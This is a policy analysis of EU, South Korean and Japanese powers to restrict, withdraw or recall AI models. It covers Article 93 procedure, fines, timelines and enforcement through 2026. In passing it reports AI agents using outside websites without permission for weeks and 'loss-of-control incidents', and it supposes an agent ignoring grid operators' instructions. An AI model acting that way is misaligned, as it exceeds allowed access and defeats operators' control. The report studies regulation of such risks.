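The terms "restrict", "withdraw" and "recall" come from product-safety law. A manufacturer that withdraws a faulty heater stops selling it, and one that recalls it also tries to get back the heaters people already have. A restricted heater stays on sale with limits, for example only to trained installers.

The AI Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models, as the definitions published by the European Commission show. Withdrawing a system means keeping copies still in the supply chain off the market. Recalling it means getting it back from the organisations that have it, taking it out of service or disabling it. Article 93 applies both words to models without explaining them, so their practical meaning depends on how the developer released the model:

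| | Model served through an API | Weights already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | The developer admits only vetted customers, blocks some requests or closes the service in one region | The developer can limit new downloads from its own page |
| Withdrawal | The developer stops supplying the model to new customers | The developer takes down its own file |
| Recall | The developer also switches the model off for existing customers | The developer asks people to delete their copies and can't check whether they do |

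A developer that publishes weights could add a check that contacts its server before the model runs, but anyone with the file could remove the check.

### The three measures in Article 93

The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 93*, lets the Commission request three kinds of measure from a provider "where necessary and appropriate":

1. steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU
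2. mitigation measures, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level"
3. restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model

The first item leaves out Article 55, which contains the systemic-risk duties. If a provider has never tested its model for help with biological weapons, the Commission can't use that item to request the test. It can instead fine the provider for breaching Article 55, do its own evaluation of the model and then request mitigation, or restrict the model until the provider has done the test.

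The Act doesn't define a "serious and substantiated concern". If a model caused a blackout in most attempts when tested on a realistic copy of a power grid's control system, that would very probably qualify, but a single success after heavy hints from the testers might not. The concern has to come from an evaluation, so an alarming incident or another government's warning can't by itself justify a mitigation request, though either could prompt the AI Office to start testing.

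The third and most severe kind of measure has no such condition. Read literally, Article 93 lets the Commission withdraw a model on less evidence than it needs to ask for a better filter. A provider would reply that EU law requires measures to be proportionate, and that a withdrawal isn't "necessary" if a filter would be enough. A court would probably agree, so the Commission would want evidence of about the same quality for both, except in an emergency. The third kind of measure also covers models in the lower tier, which matters for a model like Mistral Large 4, whose classification is unpublished.

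Before requesting any measures, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. A provider might promise to verify the identity of anyone who uses its model on industrial control systems, and to have outside testers try to get past its filters every three months. Such promises may work better than measures designed by officials, because the provider knows its own safeguards best. But the provider also has a reason to offer as little as the Commission will accept, and the public can't follow the talks.

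The European Commission can reopen a closed fining case if the provider breaks binding commitments or gave misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), a technology trade association's response to the draft rules, objected that reopening cases at any time would leave companies permanently uncertain. Some uncertainty is hard to avoid with frontier models, though, because a workaround for a working filter may be published within a few months.

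### How fines back up a "request"

A company that intentionally or negligently ignores a request under Article 93 risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so one with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, the maximum is €15 million, or 7.5 percent of its turnover. Negligence would rarely be in dispute, since the company would have the request in writing.

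Even so, a very profitable company might prefer to pay the fine. If the €20 billion company had €2 billion a year in European sales from the model, one maximum fine would equal less than four months of those sales. The Commission could presumably fine it again if it kept refusing, but the Act doesn't specify how soon. Article 101, in the text published by the European Commission, mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in its rules for setting the amount, but it authorizes only fines, so it is doubtful whether the Commission could charge a daily penalty until the company complied.

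The Commission also has no technical means of its own to switch off a model. If a foreign developer with no assets in Europe refused both to withdraw its model and to pay a fine, officials would need help from app stores, cloud companies or internet providers, none of which Article 93 covers.

### How quickly the Commission could act

Article 94 of the AI Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's general regulation on market surveillance. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the provider how to challenge it. Before taking the measure, it must give the provider at least ten working days to be heard, unless urgency makes that impossible.

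Suppose the AI Office has finished testing a model and tells the provider on 1 March 2027 that it intends to request a withdrawal. The provider has until 15 March to respond. The Commission could make the request on 16 March and give the provider a week to comply. If the provider refuses, the Commission can send it preliminary findings on 24 March, and the provider then has at least 21 days to answer. The earliest the Commission could fine the provider is 15 April, more than six weeks after the first notice.

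These are legal minimums, and real cases take much longer. The Commission opened its first formal case under the Digital Services Act, against the social network X, in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. The final period of 21 days to answer preliminary findings is a compromise. The draft allowed 14 days, while CCIA Europe wanted at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases.

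Under its procedural rules, the European Commission can order interim measures that keep a model off the market. It can do this before it opens a fining case if there is an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests. The rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), eight days after the enforcement powers.

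Interim measures may not survive a court challenge. CCIA Europe argued that EU law allows them only for AI systems, and that the Commission can't give itself a new power over models in rules meant to implement the Act. It asked the Commission to delete the provision, or at least to add a right to be heard and require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk. The Commission kept the provision without either addition. The objection has some force, because the articles the Commission relied on authorise detailed arrangements for evaluations and fining cases, and an order to stop a model is more than a procedural detail. There is no express fine for ignoring an interim measure, so the Commission would probably have to fine the company for the underlying infringement.

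It may be safer for the Commission to make an ordinary request under Article 93(1)(c) and skip the ten-day hearing on grounds of urgency. It could make that request within a day, and the AI Act explicitly provides for a fine if the developer ignores it. For a developer's own chatbot or agent, the AI Office can also use the rules on AI systems. CCIA Europe doesn't dispute the interim powers under those rules.

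A provider can challenge a withdrawal in the EU's courts, which can annul it if it is unlawful. The Court of Justice can also cancel, reduce or increase fines. A withdrawal stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. To get a suspension, the provider must apply separately and show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. Lost sales usually don't count, because money can make up for them later.

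### Stop and correction orders in South Korea

English summaries differ on when MSIT can suspend a service. Cooley writes that it can suspend one that threatens safety, while ECIPE writes that it can suspend one that fails to comply with the Act. ECIPE's version fits Article 40 better, because orders under that article follow an investigation into a breach and are meant to stop or correct it.

This power extends to the safety duty in Article 32, which Shin & Kim list among the grounds for an investigation. If a developer had never assessed its model's risks, the ministry might order an assessment and also suspend the service, arguing that offering an unassessed model is itself the violation. The developer would answer that the ministry can only order the missing assessment, and the Act doesn't clearly settle the question.

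A developer could do everything Article 32 requires and still have a dangerous model. It might assess the risk, take reasonable precautions and submit the results, and someone might then find a way around the precautions. If this isn't a breach, the ministry has nothing to correct. Under Article 93, the Commission could restrict the same model without proving that anyone had broken a rule.

Under the safety duty, a company can be fined only for disobeying an order, and the fine is at most 30 million won. A reasonable argument for this is that Article 32 requires operators to reduce risks without specifying how far, so a company could misjudge its duty in good faith, whereas an order specifies exactly what it must do. This approach also reflects the government's wish to "prioritise promotion over regulation", as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree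 for AI Basic Act spark backlash*. The drawback is that a developer can skip the assessment, wait to see whether the ministry notices, and comply only when it receives an order, without being fined.

Industry was still worried about the investigations. The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* reported fears that a single investigation could cripple a start-up, and said the government planned to soften the clause by decree. The grace period has postponed the issue, and according to Shin & Kim it also covers corrective orders.

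Other Korean statutes give the government quicker powers in particular circumstances. Under the network law, MSIT can take emergency measures against an intrusion, such as asking internet providers to block the routes an attacker is using. In a war, disaster or comparable national emergency, the telecommunications law lets MSIT restrict or suspend telecoms services. Both powers could help during an attack on the grid, but they deal with network traffic and don't require a developer to change its model.

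Privacy law has already led a developer to restrict access to its chatbot in Korea. In February 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek paused downloads of its app there after the privacy regulator raised concerns about its handling of personal data. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website still worked. In product-safety terms, this was a withdrawal without a recall. Downloads resumed in late April.

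### Japanese advice, and the laws behind it

Under Japan's AI Promotion Act, officials could advise a developer to withdraw its model, but the developer could decline.

A few other laws allow orders, each for its own kind of problem:

- The privacy commission can order a business to stop mishandling personal data, and can act faster in an emergency. In June 2023 it went no further than cautioning OpenAI about collecting sensitive data.
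- The Consumer Safety Act lets the Prime Minister act against unsafe goods and services that no other law covers, but mainly after a serious accident. The law is about harm to consumers, so a blackout caused by hackers would be an awkward fit.
- Cyber-defence legislation of May 2025, which takes effect in stages, lets specially designated police officers disable computers used in a serious cyberattack, or order the people who run them to do so.

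The third power is the most useful against an attack on the grid. It doesn't depend on how the attacker obtained the model, so the police could use it against a server running a downloaded copy. But they can use it only on a computer that is already involved in an attack or about to be, and they can't use it to take a model off the market because of a test result.

### Two models that can help attack a power grid

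An American company sells access to a frontier model through an API in all three jurisdictions. Tests show that the model can guide someone with modest skills through an attack on a power grid. A second company has published the weights of a model with the same ability.

| Authority | API model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Can request that the provider add safeguards, limit access or close the service in the EU | Can request that the provider take down its own file and close its own service |
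| MSIT | Can order the operator to correct a breach of Article 32, and perhaps to suspend the service | The same, if a file of weights counts as an AI system |
| Japanese government | Can advise the developer | Can advise the developer |
| What stays in circulation | The service in other markets, and any attack code the model has already written | Every downloaded copy, and every model people have made from one |

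The Commission's best choice for the API model is probably to restrict it. Grid operators could use the same model to find weaknesses in their own networks, so limiting it to vetted defenders is better than removing it. Withdrawal would also disable every unrelated European product built on the model, including the medical tool that summarises patient records. CCIA Europe raised this problem of effects on other companies' products, which is a good reason to give customers notice unless the danger is too urgent.

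In Korea, MSIT would first have to decide that Article 32 covers the model and then find a breach. If the developer had tested for grid attacks and installed filters, the ministry might not find one. Japanese officials could explain the danger and ask for the restriction the Commission had obtained. A developer that had already built that restriction for Europe could easily agree.

CCIA Europe is right that interim measures may be unworkable for the open-weight model, at least once people have downloaded the file. A takedown still reduces the number of new copies and makes the model harder for less skilled attackers to find. But other websites soon host copies of a popular model, and cloud companies sell access to it. A cloud company that runs the weights unchanged normally isn't the model's provider, so Article 93 doesn't apply to it.

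If a business has built the model into an AI system that presents a risk, national authorities in the EU can order it to withdraw or recall that system, normally within 15 working days. They may also be able to have a platform such as Hugging Face remove the model's weights as illegal content, though nobody seems to have tested this. Korean authorities can have internet providers block websites with certain illegal content, but blocking all of Hugging Face would cut off thousands of Korean developers who use it for harmless work. None of these measures affects a copy on an attacker's own computer.

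To be useful, regulatory action has to come before a model's weights are published, which may leave little time. Mistral offered Large 4 as a preview for 23 days before it published the weights. If the AI Office had found a grave danger in a model on that timetable, the ordinary hearing would have taken two weeks, leaving nine days for the tests and the decision. Only the urgent procedures could realistically have been fast enough. For models released before August 2025, full enforcement begins only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. By then, anyone who wants published weights will have had time to download them.

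### When the model keeps running elsewhere

A withdrawal under Article 93 applies only to the EU market. People outside the EU can keep using the model through its API, including to attack a European power grid. People in the EU can often still access it by routing their connection through another country.

Developers can comply with an order by blocking users in a single country. OpenAI did this in Italy for about four weeks after the country's privacy authority acted against ChatGPT in March 2023, and it kept serving users elsewhere. The American export control of June 2026 had a much wider effect because it depended on nationality, which Anthropic couldn't reliably check. A European order based on location would probably have an effect closer to that of the Italian order.

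For misuse, mitigation can therefore protect Europe better than withdrawal. A filter that blocks help with grid attacks for every customer also blocks it for attackers abroad. The Commission could argue that it may request such a filter because users anywhere can endanger Europe. The provider could answer that the Act governs only what it supplies in the EU. In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the Court of Justice held that EU law didn't require a search engine to remove links worldwide, but didn't forbid authorities from ordering it. Binding commitments would avoid the dispute, since the provider can promise to install the filter everywhere in return for staying on the European market.

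The EU market gives the Commission considerable bargaining power over a company that sells to large European businesses, but less over one that earns little there and might prefer to leave.

A regional withdrawal works much better when the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. If an agent in the control rooms of European grid operators starts ignoring instructions, switching it off there removes most of the immediate danger, even if the same model still runs in Texas. The model could still reach Europe over the internet, but it would no longer have the operators' passwords.

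## Enforcement so far and what limits it

The power to restrict or withdraw a model protects people only if the authority is willing and able to use it. By early December 2026, four months after its powers over model providers took effect, the European Commission had sent formal questions to more than 30 companies. It does not appear to have announced an evaluation, a corrective measure or a fine under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. South Korea's science ministry was still observing its grace period, and the Japanese government has no penalties to impose.

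### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August. Mondaq may have taken its date from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, published on the weekend of 29 August. The Commission confirmed the requests to the press on 1 September, according to *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (Boursorama, 2026), but doesn't appear to have published the date it sent them.

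About 10 companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety, and about 20 received questions on copyright and training data. Virkkunen gave these figures in an October interview reported in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions, but the Commission's spokesman gave that number for both groups together. The Commission hasn't published its list of providers that it thinks have a model with systemic risk, but the figure of 10 gives some indication of how many there are.

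The safety questions cover how a developer protects its models from theft by people or other AI systems, and how it monitors the models' use after release. They also cover what access the developer gives outside evaluators and what it does about their recommendations, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. The Commission enclosed guidance on how outside evaluations should work. These safety topics are sensible places to start, especially theft, because no later order can recover stolen weights. The Commission sent the copyright questions to companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

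The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which caused some confusion about whether companies had to reply. In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a "simple" request, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. According to Mondaq, the AI Act makes the same distinction for AI systems under the AI Office's supervision. It makes no such distinction for models. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 91*, the provider "shall supply the information requested", so a developer has to answer questions about its model whatever the letter's title. It could decline only questions about a chatbot or other system that the Office asked under the separate rules for systems.

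At first the Commission wouldn't say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Virkkunen confirmed on 9 October that they were, along with several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The AI Office has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their loss-of-control incidents, but it doesn't appear to have published any replies. It may find the rules harder to enforce against the Chinese companies, since none of the leading ones has signed the EU code and a fine could be hard to collect.

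### The warning of 11 September

At a press briefing on 11 September, a reporter asked Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. He answered that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases.

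Regnier was mostly describing Article 93, although Cornelißen's headline calls his statement a threat. He named no model and set no deadline. He also overstated enforcement by calling the Act "fully enforced", since the Commission had only asked questions so far. The statement is still informative for developers because the Commission had apparently never before mentioned recalls in connection with particular incidents.

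Virkkunen went further in October, saying that a company that considers its system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market, though she suspected that some companies' warnings about their own products were marketing. OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity five weeks earlier and had then begun to release it. The Commission doesn't appear to have requested any restriction. It may have been satisfied with OpenAI's safeguards, or it may not have finished checking them, but outsiders can't tell which.

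### Staff and expertise

In July 2026, the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, a Commission official told Tech Policy Press. Chloé Touzet, policy lead at the non-profit SaferAI, estimated that about 35 people worked on enforcement, roughly one for each company that received a request in August. The Office also has to enforce rules on banned practices and transparency for the AI systems it supervises.

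The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. If all 38 went to the compliance and safety teams, those teams would have 110 people. The think tank Pour Demain, in a report cited by Lawfare, recommends at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

A single fining case could take up much of this capacity. Under the European Commission's procedural rules, a company facing a fine can have outside lawyers and technical experts examine the file. Officials must weigh the confidentiality of each document before disclosing it to the company itself, and a large developer can afford to contest every step of the case.

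Hiring more lawyers would not solve the technical problem of evaluating models. Virkkunen told interviewers that the newest models are increasingly hard to evaluate, and that doing it well takes very skilled people and enough time. The Office can call on the Scientific Panel and on Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist it appointed as its lead scientific adviser. Advisers can help choose tests, but the Office still needs people to run them and interpret the results.

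The Commission hasn't said that it dropped or delayed a case for lack of staff. The closest thing to a documented failure is that independent researchers, not the AI Office, found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki and RubyGems. Even a much larger office might have missed both. The Office's new whistleblower tool may do more than extra staff to reveal such cases, because an employee who reports a skipped test or an ignored alarm can save officials months of work.

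### American pressure

Most of the companies the Commission would need to act against are American, and the US government objects strongly to European digital rules. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", Tech Policy Press reported in July.

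American officials have already moved from criticism to action over the EU's digital rules. In December 2025, after the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the US trade representative named Mistral among the European companies that could face fees or restrictions in America if the EU continued on this course. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and four campaigners from entering the United States.

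There is no public evidence that this pressure has stopped the Commission from enforcing the AI Act. It sent its first requests within weeks of Trump's warning, and OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. In January 2026 it also opened an investigation into X over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). But neither step has yet had serious consequences for an American developer. The pressure will matter most when the Commission is considering a large fine or a withdrawal, and outsiders would struggle to tell a delay for diplomatic reasons from careful preparation.

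Europe also relies on American goodwill for its cyber defence. ENISA's access to American cyber models depends on agreements that another export control like the one in June 2026 could override. A Commission official deciding whether to act against Anthropic or OpenAI would have to consider that risk.

The developers' own position may help the Commission a little, because it is harder to present a European demand for outside testing as an attack on American industry when American companies ask for such testing themselves. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluation and safety checks as models reach particular capability levels, and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported a more measured pace, according to 윤.

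### Delayed and withheld releases

A company that dislikes the EU's rules can release a product in the EU late or not at all. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but in the EU only in July, after Ireland's privacy regulator complained that it had received too little information. In 2024, Meta said it would not release its multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. The licences for Llama 3.2's multimodal models and for Llama 4 excluded people and companies based in the EU, although they could still use products that others had built with the models.

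Both cases came before the Commission could enforce the AI Act against model providers, and privacy law was the main obstacle. No developer appears to have said that it kept a frontier model out of Europe because of Article 55. Mythos is a doubtful example of a model withheld for that reason, because Anthropic at first kept it from nearly everyone.

Developers still have some leverage because they can withdraw a model from the EU. European businesses that depend on the model will complain if they lose it. If the Commission expects such complaints, it may accept weaker commitments to keep a developer in the market. Cornelißen already advises project managers to treat a model's availability in the EU as a separate risk and to consider a second supplier.

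Withholding a model from Europe, like withdrawing it there, doesn't protect Europeans from attackers elsewhere. A licence that excludes Europeans protects them even less, because criminals can ignore it and download the weights. But a delayed European launch can mean that the law is working. Google changed Bard's privacy controls and gave users more information before launching it in Europe. If a developer spent four months fixing weak safeguards against biological misuse before releasing a model in the EU, the delay would be a success for Article 55.

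### Early use of the powers or more dialogue

Before the powers took effect, researchers and civil society groups wrote to Virkkunen and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, asking them to use the powers "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the regime's credibility depends on imposing penalties where appropriate. Touzet, whose organisation was one of those behind the letter, told Tech Policy Press that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. The six months end in early February 2027. She wanted the Commission to concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models and suggested starting with cyber risks. She also warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because no visible incident had given warning of them.

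The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical compliance dialogues with developers as a "first tool of choice" and says that the AI Office may use its formal powers when the dialogues aren't sufficient. It also says that in one important way nothing would change in August, except that the dialogues might intensify.

The Office has good reasons to use technical dialogues rather than fining cases. A small office can improve several companies' practices in the time one fining case would take. Engineers may explain a weakness more openly in a technical meeting than in a written reply checked by lawyers. The dialogues had also been running for a year, so the Office could build on them.

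The events of 2026 suggest that dialogue may not be enough. OpenAI had signed the code and was in regular contact with the Office, yet its agents used outside websites without permission for weeks. Confidential talks also leave other companies unaware of what the Office considers unacceptable, which they could learn from a published decision.

Besides talking to developers and fining them, the Commission can evaluate a model with systemic risk without accusing its developer of anything. The result would give both sides firmer evidence to discuss. Evaluating one leading model and publishing a summary would meet much of the campaigners' demand without ending the cooperation the Commission values. It would also show whether the Office has the skill to carry out evaluations, its most important source of information.

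### The Korean grace period

South Korea's grace period runs for at least a year from 22 January 2026. The Korea Herald reported that the ministry would carry out no investigations and impose no sanctions during this time. That is the general rule, but ZDNet Korea (2026) reported a day before the Act took effect that both remained possible in exceptional cases, such as fatal accidents or grave human rights violations. The grace period is the ministry's own policy and isn't part of the Act, so developers' legal duties still apply and the ministry can change the policy.

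The ministry's stated exceptions come too late for the worst risks. They wouldn't clearly apply if a test showed that a model could help someone make a pathogen, because nobody would have died yet, although the words "such as" leave the ministry some room to act. If an AI agent shut down a hospital and patients died, the ministry could investigate, but it could only prevent a repeat.

In January, officials said they might extend the grace period depending on international standards and market conditions, but the ministry doesn't appear to have announced a decision. Korean companies can cite the EU's delay of its high-risk rules to argue for more time on the similar high-impact rules, but not on frontier duties, which the EU has begun to enforce. Ending the grace period would change little for frontier developers as long as the ministry believes that no model meets the criteria.

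### The Korean debate and the November framework

Amodei's call for a slower pace led Korean journalists to re-examine the AI Basic Act. On 16 September, 윤 wrote that Korean law already set a "danger line" beyond which developers must assess and reduce risks, and saw some common ground with Amodei's checkpoints. 윤 also named AI agents as a problem the Act had yet to address.

The comparison with Amodei's proposal makes the Korean Act seem stricter than it is. Amodei wants outsiders to evaluate models when they reach certain capabilities, while Article 32 uses a compute threshold and doesn't require outside evaluation.

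Two days earlier, 정 (2026), in *AGI 향해 질주하는 AI…속도조절론 속 한국 해법은 '안전한 가속'*, had proposed "safe acceleration". On this view, Korea should not slow down while it is trying to catch up with the United States and China, but it should improve its safety testing and control at the same time, because these may become a new basis for competition. This is a good commercial reason to expand the Korean AISI, but a much weaker reason to hold back a Korean model that fails a test.

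South Korea's national AI strategy committee approved a framework for AI legislation on 6 November. Legislators had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous four-year parliament, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. The committee wants ministries to amend the AI Basic Act, other existing laws or their decrees before proposing new statutes. It would rather clarify current rules for businesses than add duties.

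The framework allows separate laws for defence and national security, which the AI Basic Act excludes, and for matters such as data centres where speed helps industry. It also provides for quick legislation on dangers that existing law can't handle.

Finalising the safety notice under Article 32 would fit this framework well because it would clarify an existing duty. The August bill on high-risk models fits less well because, although it amends the AI Basic Act as the committee prefers, it would probably add duties for developers. A new national security law could in principle cover dangerous commercial models, but the gap the committee wants to fill mainly concerns military and security uses. The committee will help ministries apply the framework and monitor whether they do, but the National Assembly can still pass laws that do not follow it.

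### Japanese practice and reform proposals

The Japanese government can study cases and give advice, but it doesn't appear to have publicly used this power against a frontier developer over a catastrophic risk. In the nearest case, in January 2026, the Cabinet Office asked X to prevent the chatbot Grok from producing sexualised images of real people. The responsible minister said the government would consider legal options if X didn't improve. It isn't clear whether the request relied on the AI Promotion Act. The Commission's investigation of X over similar images can end in a fine, whereas the Japanese government would need another statute to go beyond a request.

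Officials may also have advised developers in private. If so, the public can't tell what they asked for or whether anyone listened.

No 2026 proposal for binding duties on frontier developers seems to have gained the Japanese government's support. The Liberal Democratic Party's May white paper calls the AI Promotion Act "a starting point, not a destination". Its opening chapters call for safety to be designed into systems from the start and for new thinking about who is responsible for AI agents, but they don't propose enforceable duties for the developers of the most capable models. The cabinet is due to revise the AI Basic Plan around the end of the year. The revision could change the government's priorities, but it couldn't create penalties.

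In February 2024, one of the party's working groups drafted a stricter bill, under which the state would designate developers of the largest models, require them to test for safety and report to the government, and penalise those that didn't comply. The government chose a law without penalties instead. A serious incident in Japan could revive the idea, and legislators could then start from the 2024 draft.
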